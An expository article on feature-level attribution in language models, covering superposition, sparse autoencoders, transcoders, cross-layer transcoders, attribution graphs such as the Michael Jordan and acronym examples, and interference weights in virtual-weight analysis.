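# Feature-Level Attribution in Language Models: What It Can and Cannot Establish About Circuits

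## Transformers, features and circuits: the background

Feature-level attribution is a method for explaining individual outputs of a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Researchers split the model's internal activity into many small parts called features, calculate how much each feature added to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a network. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained models.

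In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model continued with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The output alone does not show which steps produced it. Training may have tied the name to the sport so tightly that the model needs only a single lookup. Or the word "sport" may make the names of all sports more likely, while "Michael Jordan" favours basketball. The network that Ameisen and colleagues drew for this prompt has one path from "sport" and another from the name, but how much to trust it depends on what its parts are and where they came from.

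### How a transformer produces the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The splits can be odd. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" with a space before it is often one token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

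A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither overwrites the stream. Each adds a vector to it, so after $L$ layers the stream at a given position is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_\ell$ is what attention added in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP added. Attribution rests on this sum. Because the terms simply add up, a researcher can take the final vector and ask how much of it came from any one of them. The terms do still depend on one another, since what the twelfth MLP adds depends on everything already in the stream when it reads.

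Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In the example the model has to predict the next token from the stream at "of", and the name stands several tokens back, so attention must carry something forward. It does this through several attention heads that run side by side, and each head does two separable jobs. The query-key part (QK) settles where the head looks. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to that point, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. The output-value part (OV) settles what the head copies. At position $t$ the head adds

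$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

to the stream, where $x_s$ is the stream it reads at position $s$, $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight, and $W_O W_V$ is a fixed matrix.

This division of labour has a drawback that is visible in very small models. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one head in a one-layer model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The current word affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", not which words the head then makes more likely.

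The MLP works on each position by itself. It computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

and each of its hidden units is a neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through the nonlinear function $\sigma$ (in the original transformer a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. There are typically four times as many neurons in one MLP layer as there are entries in the stream. The nonlinearity is what makes MLPs awkward for attribution: the effect of one input on a neuron depends on whether the other inputs have already pushed it above zero.

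Before each part reads the stream, the model normalizes it, which roughly means rescaling the vector to a standard size. The scale depends on the whole vector, so any one contribution has less effect when the rest grows. But on a single prompt the scale is a known number, so researchers can hold it fixed and still treat the stream as a sum. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves normalization out of its equations.

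After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result for a token is its logit, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If "basketball" has a probability of 65% and another word has 5%, "basketball" is 13 times as likely, so its logit is higher by ln 13, or about 2.6. A feature that adds the same amount to the logits of "basketball" and "football" doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other.

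### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious units for describing a model's steps. Early work on image models used them with some success, but soon found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Tracing steps through the connections between such neurons is harder still. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

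The leading explanation for why training would produce such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the work on superposition, a feature is primarily a property of the input, and the hypothesis is that each such property has its own direction in activation space. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

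In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, because reading off one direction also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

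*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows why sharing a dimension works better when features are rare. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores both. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. This fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. Both readings are then wrong, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. At $p = 0.5$, the two errors are equal.

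The toy models show that superposition can happen. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues explain why with an example of two features stored along two neurons, one each. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Researchers also dispute whether language-model neurons are as unreadable as they were thought to be in 2023. But at the time the argument persuaded most researchers, and they began looking for directions.

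### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

If an activation vector is the sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from many examples. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes the connection explicit. The usual tool is a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes an activation vector $h$ from one place in the model and tries to rebuild it:

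$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, and each entry is the activation of one feature. Each feature has a row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when and how strongly it is active, and a column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector.

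Training pursues two aims at once, and they pull against each other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, the total activation of all features multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. It keeps most features at zero on any given token. Penalizing the number of active features would be preferable, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Training could lower the total activation without making the features sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to match, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one.

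In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the work reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Later dictionaries contain tens of millions of features. Researchers choose the dictionary size in advance, so these figures do not measure how many concepts a model holds.

From here on, "feature" means a learned direction of this kind, which is active on few inputs and which we treat as a unit of meaning or computation. Whether a feature matches a unit in the model's own computation is a separate question.

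An SAE describes the vector at one place in a model, but not how the model computes the vector at the next. Even with SAE features from before and after an MLP, it is hard to tell how the first produce the second, because SAE features typically blend many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this feature activates a certain feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish surname feature would do so on other inputs.

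Their answer is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network that imitates the MLP. It has the same two equations as the SAE and a different target. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and tries to produce the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A trained transcoder can replace the MLP, whose computation is hard to trace, with a list of features that each read from one direction and write to another.

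Using transcoders instead of SAEs does not seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The evidence on accuracy is less settled. In their tests on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at the same sparsity. But in results released with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, transcoders did worse than SAEs on six layers of one model. Shi and colleagues point out that differences in tuning could explain the disagreement.

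A transcoder for each layer still leaves some duplication. A direction stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so transcoders in successive layers may each learn the same feature again, and a traced path then runs through a string of near-copies. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) removes these. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define it by

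$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read there, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the attempted copy of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU gives zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The features of all layers train together. The reconstruction term is the squared error of $\hat{y}^\ell$ summed over layers, and the sparsity term is

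$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\;a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

with $c$ another constant that the researcher sets. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the feature's decoder vectors closes off the trick of small activations and long columns.

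A CLT is larger than a set of separate transcoders because it needs more decoder matrices. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers and has 17 encoders. It has 153 decoder matrices, one for every pair of a reading layer and a layer at or after it, while separate transcoders would need 17. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for this model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Barez and colleagues cite an estimate that training one for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take 3,844 hours on an H100 processor.

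### Circuits, 2020 to 2026

A circuit is a subset of a model's units and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The idea goes back to Olah and colleagues, who defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. They read circuits directly from the weights of InceptionV1, where, for example, early curve detectors feed into later ones. The choice of units has changed since then.

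Between 2021 and 2023, the units of circuit analysis were mostly attention heads. Elhage and colleagues began in 2021 with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLPs. They found induction heads, which work in pairs across two layers. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. The other looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Later work moved to GPT-2 small, which has both attention and MLP layers. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced the heads that complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit for a task like this, researchers assemble a set of similar prompts and look for the smallest group of heads and MLP layers that preserves the model's performance on them. These circuits treat each MLP layer as a single unit, although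 it contains thousands of neurons.

In 2024, work on feature circuits began to look inside model components. Marks and colleagues inserted SAE features into the model's computation and estimated each feature's effect on a task. According to Shi and colleagues, roughly 100 features accounted for most of a 70-million-parameter model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to re-examine a circuit in GPT-2 small that earlier work had found at the level of heads and MLP layers. This circuit picks a later year when a sentence gives the year in which something began.

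In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* introduced the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with CLT features and trace a single prompt through the resulting replacement model. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for the part of the activity that the features fail to reconstruct. Each edge is a direct attribution, meaning the part of a feature's input, or of a logit, that comes directly from one earlier node. The researchers calculate these attributions with the attention patterns and normalization fixed at their values from the original run. The graph therefore shows what the attention heads copied (OV) but not why they attended where they did (QK).

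The method does not depend on CLTs. *Circuit Tracing* also allows single-layer transcoders or plain neurons as nodes, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which automates the slow grouping and labelling of nodes, compares graphs built on neurons with graphs built on transcoders. The larger change between 2023 and 2025 was that circuits went from describing a task coarsely, as a group of heads that maintains performance on a set of prompts, to describing a single output in much finer detail, as an attribution graph.

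### Five claims about a traced feature

People who present a feature circuit may be claiming quite different things. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from the bare presence of some information in the activations up to an account that correctly predicts what the model would do under new conditions. They add that the levels are no chain of logical implications, and the same caution applies to a circuit traced on one prompt. A feature may well affect the output without contributing to it directly, by way of other features. For the Michael Jordan prompt, with a feature that researchers have labelled "basketball", the claims in rising order of strength are these:

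1. **The feature is active.** Its value at some token of the prompt is above zero. This is a reading from the second network, and it leaves open whether the model makes any use of the direction in question.
2. **The feature contributes directly to the output.** Some of the logit for "basketball" comes straight from the vector that the feature writes. That is arithmetic on a single run with attention patterns and normalization held fixed, and other features may cancel the contribution or duplicate it.
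3. **Changing the feature changes the output.** If researchers switch the feature off while the model runs, "basketball" becomes less likely. Only an experiment on the original model can support this, and a positive result still does not reveal the route by which the effect arrived.
4. **The traced path is how the model did it.** The model went from the name to basketball features to the word, in the way the graph depicts. Training pushes a CLT to match the outputs of the MLPs, and a network can match outputs while computing them differently.
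5. **The model does this in general.** The same path carries the answer when the wording changes, or when the prompt names another athlete and another sport. A graph of one prompt contains no other prompts, so evidence for this claim has to come from outside it.

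## Direct attribution from one feature to another

To measure how much one feature contributed to a later one, researchers have to divide the later feature's input among all its sources. The nonlinear MLPs in an ordinary transformer prevent a clean division. To build an attribution graph, researchers therefore rewrite the model for each prompt so that the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.

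Dunefsky and colleagues worked out the core of the method in 2024. Suppose $z$ is the activation of a feature before an MLP and $z'$ is the activation of a feature after it. With SAE features, the obvious measure of contribution is $z\,\partial z'/\partial z$, the activation times the gradient. But the gradient passes through the MLP, so it changes from prompt to prompt. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the contribution is instead

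$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. Only $z_s$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends.

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues started from one feature, kept its largest contributors, repeated this for each of those, and merged the strongest paths. Ameisen and colleagues calculated contributions the same way and added cross-layer features, error nodes and pruning based on the whole graph.

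### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The researcher first runs the model normally on the prompt and records the output of every MLP, the attention pattern of every head, and the scale that each normalization step divided by.

Next, the researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoder features. The features reproduce the MLPs' outputs imperfectly, and small errors grow from layer to layer. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of a set of prompts that the original completes correctly but without great confidence. So the researcher adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's output on this prompt minus the features' output. With these terms, every activation and logit matches the original run exactly. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model.

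The match covers only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to the Qwen-3 family, explains that this is because the error terms are specific to the input. Errors recorded on a sentence about Michael Jordan would be wrong for any other sentence. Each error term is a constant in the rewritten model, so its node in the graph has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and a trace that reaches it stops there.

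The last step is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scales at their recorded values, which makes each head a linear operation. However, the graph then cannot explain where the heads attend, which on some prompts is the most important part of the computation.

### The weight of an edge

An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$, and its weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

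where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same product for models that take images as well as text. Written out for the features of a CLT, it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{\text{enc},t}\;J_{\ell}\;W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

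where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and the target read the stream. The sum has one term for each layer that the source writes to before the target reads. From right to left, each term takes the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, carries it to the target's layer and token position, and measures how strongly the target's encoder responds to it.

The matrix $J_\ell$, a Jacobian, does the carrying. It holds the derivative of every entry of the stream where the target reads with respect to every entry of the stream where the source writes, while the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization scales stay fixed. Because nothing nonlinear is left between the two points, the Jacobian is a sum over routes:

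$$J_\ell = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

Each route $p$ leads from the source's position to the target's in steps of one layer. At each step, the vector either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's matrix $W_O W_V$. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of these steps. Routes through other features do not count here because they appear in the graph as chains of separate edges.

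Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 on an early token, and two attention heads carry its vector to the target's position with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.25. For either head, the target's encoder would respond with 2 if the attention weight were 1. The heads therefore contribute 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so $w$ is 1.5. The edge is the source's activation times $w$, or 2 × 1.5 = 3.

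In practice, a single backward pass from the target's encoder vector replaces multiplying out the routes one by one. It gives the gradient at every earlier point in the model, and with it the edges from all sources. The compute needed for a full graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. If the target is a logit, the token's unembedding vector replaces the encoder vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average unembedding vector of all tokens, which removes the part of a contribution that would raise every logit equally.

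### A share of a sum

Since every route into a feature is linear, the feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

If the encoder also has a constant bias, this only shifts the threshold that the sum has to exceed.

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and three incoming edges. The source from the example above contributes +3, another feature contributes −2, and an error node contributes +0.5. The input is their sum, 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 1.5.

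If the researcher removes the +3 source, the input falls to −1.5 and the feature switches off. Its activity falls by only 1.5, to zero, rather than by 3. Weakening the source to +2.4 would also switch the feature off, because the input would be 0.9, which is below the threshold. Removing the −2 source raises the activity from 1.5 to 3.5, a change of exactly 2, because the input stays above the threshold throughout.

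An attribution is a share of a sum, and it need not equal the effect of removing the source. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, therefore calculate the effect of removal separately, as

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(h - A)$$

where $f$ is the feature's activity, $h$ its input and $A$ the contribution under test. For the +3 source this gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Even this covers only the direct connection. If the +3 source is also what activates the −2 source, removing it takes away both.

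The edges would still add up exactly if a transcoder's features reconstructed nothing, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of the MLPs. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the features are good. It also doesn't guarantee that the original model would respond to a change the way the local replacement model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point but can diverge from it further away. Experiments are needed to determine how closely the two models agree after a change.

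### Influence, pruning and graph scores

On a typical prompt, about a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most of these edges hardly matter. Finding the ones that do requires following indirect paths as well as the edges that end at the output, because a feature may affect the output only through other features.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate an indirect influence for every node. They replace each edge by its absolute value and divide by the total of all edges into the same target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. In the toy case, the edges of +3, −2 and +0.5 become 55%, 36% and 9%. If $\bar A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

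$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I-\bar A)^{-1} - I$$

The term $\bar A$ covers direct edges, $\bar A^2$ covers paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Because edges only run forward through the model, the series is finite. A node's overall score is its influence on the logits, weighted by the probability of each token.

Suppose the toy feature supplies 50% of the input to a logit, and the +3 source supplies another 20% directly. The influence of the +3 source is then 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.55, or about 0.47. The −2 source, which affects the logit only through the toy feature, has an influence of 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18. Its influence is positive even though its contribution to the feature is negative, because taking absolute values discards the sign. A node with high influence is therefore important to the result, but it may have either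 helped or hindered it.

Pruning uses these scores in two steps. The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they hold 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until they hold 98%. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The thresholds are a matter of taste, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and they affect the picture a good deal. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", they report these results:

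| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score in the table is one of two measures of how much of a graph consists of features rather than error. Each node gets some share of its direct input from features and tokens, and the rest from error nodes. The score is the average of the first share over all nodes, weighted by their influence. In a pruned graph, removed nodes also count as errors.

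The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it accounts for whole paths. The calculation traces influence back from the output, dividing it at each node in proportion to the incoming edges. Every path ends at an input token or an error node, and the score is the share of influence that ends at input tokens. If every node receives 80% of its input from known sources, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. But only 64% of the influence can be traced back two steps without reaching an error node, and only 41% can be traced back four.

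Shorter paths are thus one reason cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do better on this score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph built with a CLT has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures are 0.78 and 0.37. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output has 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The separate transcoders also produce a chain of seven edges consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merges into features of the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, although the original model may build up the concept over many layers.

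More recent open-source CLTs reach similar or higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures come from other models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the dictionaries against Anthropic's. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, shows both scores for the part of a graph that a user has sorted into groups. Under the definitions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only connections through the grouped features count as explained, so the scores also depend on how much grouping the user has done.

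The scores measure only how much of the rewritten model's arithmetic runs through features, not whether the features are labeled correctly or whether the original model reaches its output the same way.

Attribution graphs for long prompts are hard to work with even after pruning, because the number of nodes grows with every token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) avoid this by training an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. Their graphs have one set of nodes per layer for each turn, instead of for each token, but lose the detail of individual tokens. When they used the SAE to reconstruct single tokens, its error was larger than the activations themselves.

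### The acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". Because the organization is invented, the model can't have memorized the acronym and has to build it from the words in the name.

The output is a single token, so the model has to produce the D, the A and the G at once. In the graph, three main paths lead to this token, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path begins with features active on the word. These feed into features at the final position that promote tokens with the word's first letter in the right place, such as an A in second place for "Analytics". The letter features feed into features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and these raise its logit.

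Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit. This edge represents information that attention heads copied forward and no later MLP feature processed. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one also raise the logit. Without these features, the graph would explain which letters the model produced but not why it was writing an acronym.

"National" has hardly any influence on the logit, which makes some sense because the prompt already contains the N. But the model still has to start with the second word of the name and not the first, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by directing attention. The frozen attention patterns would hide such an effect, so the graph can't show whether they are right. A weak edge means that little passed directly from one node to another, but the source could still be important in a way that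 the graph does not record.

The three paths also look tidy partly because Ameisen and colleagues grouped features together. Three different features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings and contexts. For this prompt, they matter only because the word begins with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore treated them as one supernode. They grouped features by hand after finding that no automatic method they tried was good enough, and they did not measure how much of the graph's influence the simplified diagrams keep.

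The researchers tested the diagram on the original model. For each supernode, they set every feature to the negative of its usual value and observed the other supernodes. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and the features that promote tokens beginning with "DA" responded to both "Digital" and "Analytics". These results fit the graph, but suppressing the feature for A in the second place had only a minor effect on the logit. The researchers attribute this to the supernode having only one feature, compared with six for D in the first place, and to its acting on the logit only indirectly. Suppressing it at five times the strength did produce an effect.

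These results support the graph's general layout more than its exact edge weights. The researchers kept attention fixed during the tests, as they had in the graph, and for each supernode they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the logit.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws graphs of this kind for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user supplies a prompt, and by default the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. Neuronpedia lets users run the same tool on two smaller models without programming.

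Hanna and colleagues traced how the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph has Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they reversed the Texas features and strongly activated California features instead, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. An earlier study had reported the same intermediate step in a larger model, so the finding is not limited to one model or one set of features. But each graph covers only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task.

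### Weights that hold on every prompt

One way to get beyond single prompts would be to drop the activations and look only at the connections between features. For two CLT features, the part of the connection that runs straight through the residual stream is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \Big\rangle$$

This number is a virtual weight. It is computed from the decoder and encoder vectors, not stored in the model, and is the same on every prompt. The edge in an attribution graph is the virtual weight times the source's activation, plus whatever attention heads carry from source to target on that prompt. If the virtual weight $V_{st}$ is 0.9 and attention heads carry nothing, the edge is 1.8 when the source's activation is 2, 0.45 when it is 0.5, and zero when the source is inactive.

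A complete table of virtual weights would be a kind of wiring diagram for the replacement model, but many of its largest entries seem to be meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, and found that many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, they checked how often connected features were active together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined two features that were never active at the same time. Such a connection has no effect in practice, because the target is inactive whenever the source is active.

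Superposition makes it hard to avoid interference weights, which connect features only because their directions overlap. If three features have to share a plane, the best arrangement is to point them 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two unit vectors is then −0.5. Each feature therefore has a negative weight to the other two, even if nothing in the task links them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied this with 100 features in 20 dimensions, in a network that only had to output each feature unchanged. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also had many weights between different features. When a second copy was trained from a different random start, the useful weights reappeared but the interference weights were different.

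Researchers can't always remove interference weights by ignoring small weights. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. The note reporting this result is informal, and its authors ask readers to treat it as preliminary. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. A graph of one prompt contains only the features active on that prompt, so it leaves out connections between features that never occur together.

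### Correcting for co-activation

The same idea can help with virtual weights. If two features are never active together, the connection between them can be discounted, and if they often are, it counts for more. One version, which Dunefsky and colleagues also used, is expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

This is the average contribution of the source over a large body of text, counting only the tokens where the target is active. Since weak activations are often hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues prefer to weight each token by how active the target is, which gives target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

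$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

For the game feature, ranking by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But TWERA also puts some connections with extremely small virtual weights at the top because the two features are so often active together. In those cases, the ranking reflects co-activation more than connection strength.

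TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. Suppose one feature has a weight of −5 to another and always prevents it from activating. The two are never active together, so TWERA gives the connection a value of zero, as if it were interference. Neither ERA nor TWERA includes contributions carried by attention. Another approach is to look only at features that are active on a narrow set of prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition, but this doesn't describe the model as a whole.

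### A one-layer model in full

Until 2026, researchers had demonstrated interference weights only in toy models and had only inferred them in real ones. Turner and colleagues then identified individual interference weights in a trained transformer by measuring how each weight affects the model's predictions. They chose a very small model, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. After training a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP, they multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the model's parameter count.

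In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Because the weight connects a token directly to a logit, a badly trained feature can't be the cause.

The model still predicts the right word because the logit for each token is a sum over several paths. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly, but none ranks it first, so reading off the top entry of any single path would have given the wrong answer.

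To sort the weights, Turner and colleagues measured two things. The effectiveness of a weight is roughly how much the output probabilities change when it is removed. For a weight $w$ that leads to a logit, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token in question. The factor $p(1-p)$ explains how a large weight can have next to no effect. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 whenever the source is active, the factor is about 0.0001, while for a token at 30% it is 0.21. Doubling the weight multiplies the result by only four, which can't make up for a difference of two thousand. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

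Helpfulness, the other measure, is the average rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) when the weight is removed. If the loss falls instead, the weight was harmful. This measure comes closest to a direct test of whether a weight is useful, but it takes a lot of compute. Estimating it for a sample of 7,765 weights required running a billion tokens through the model.

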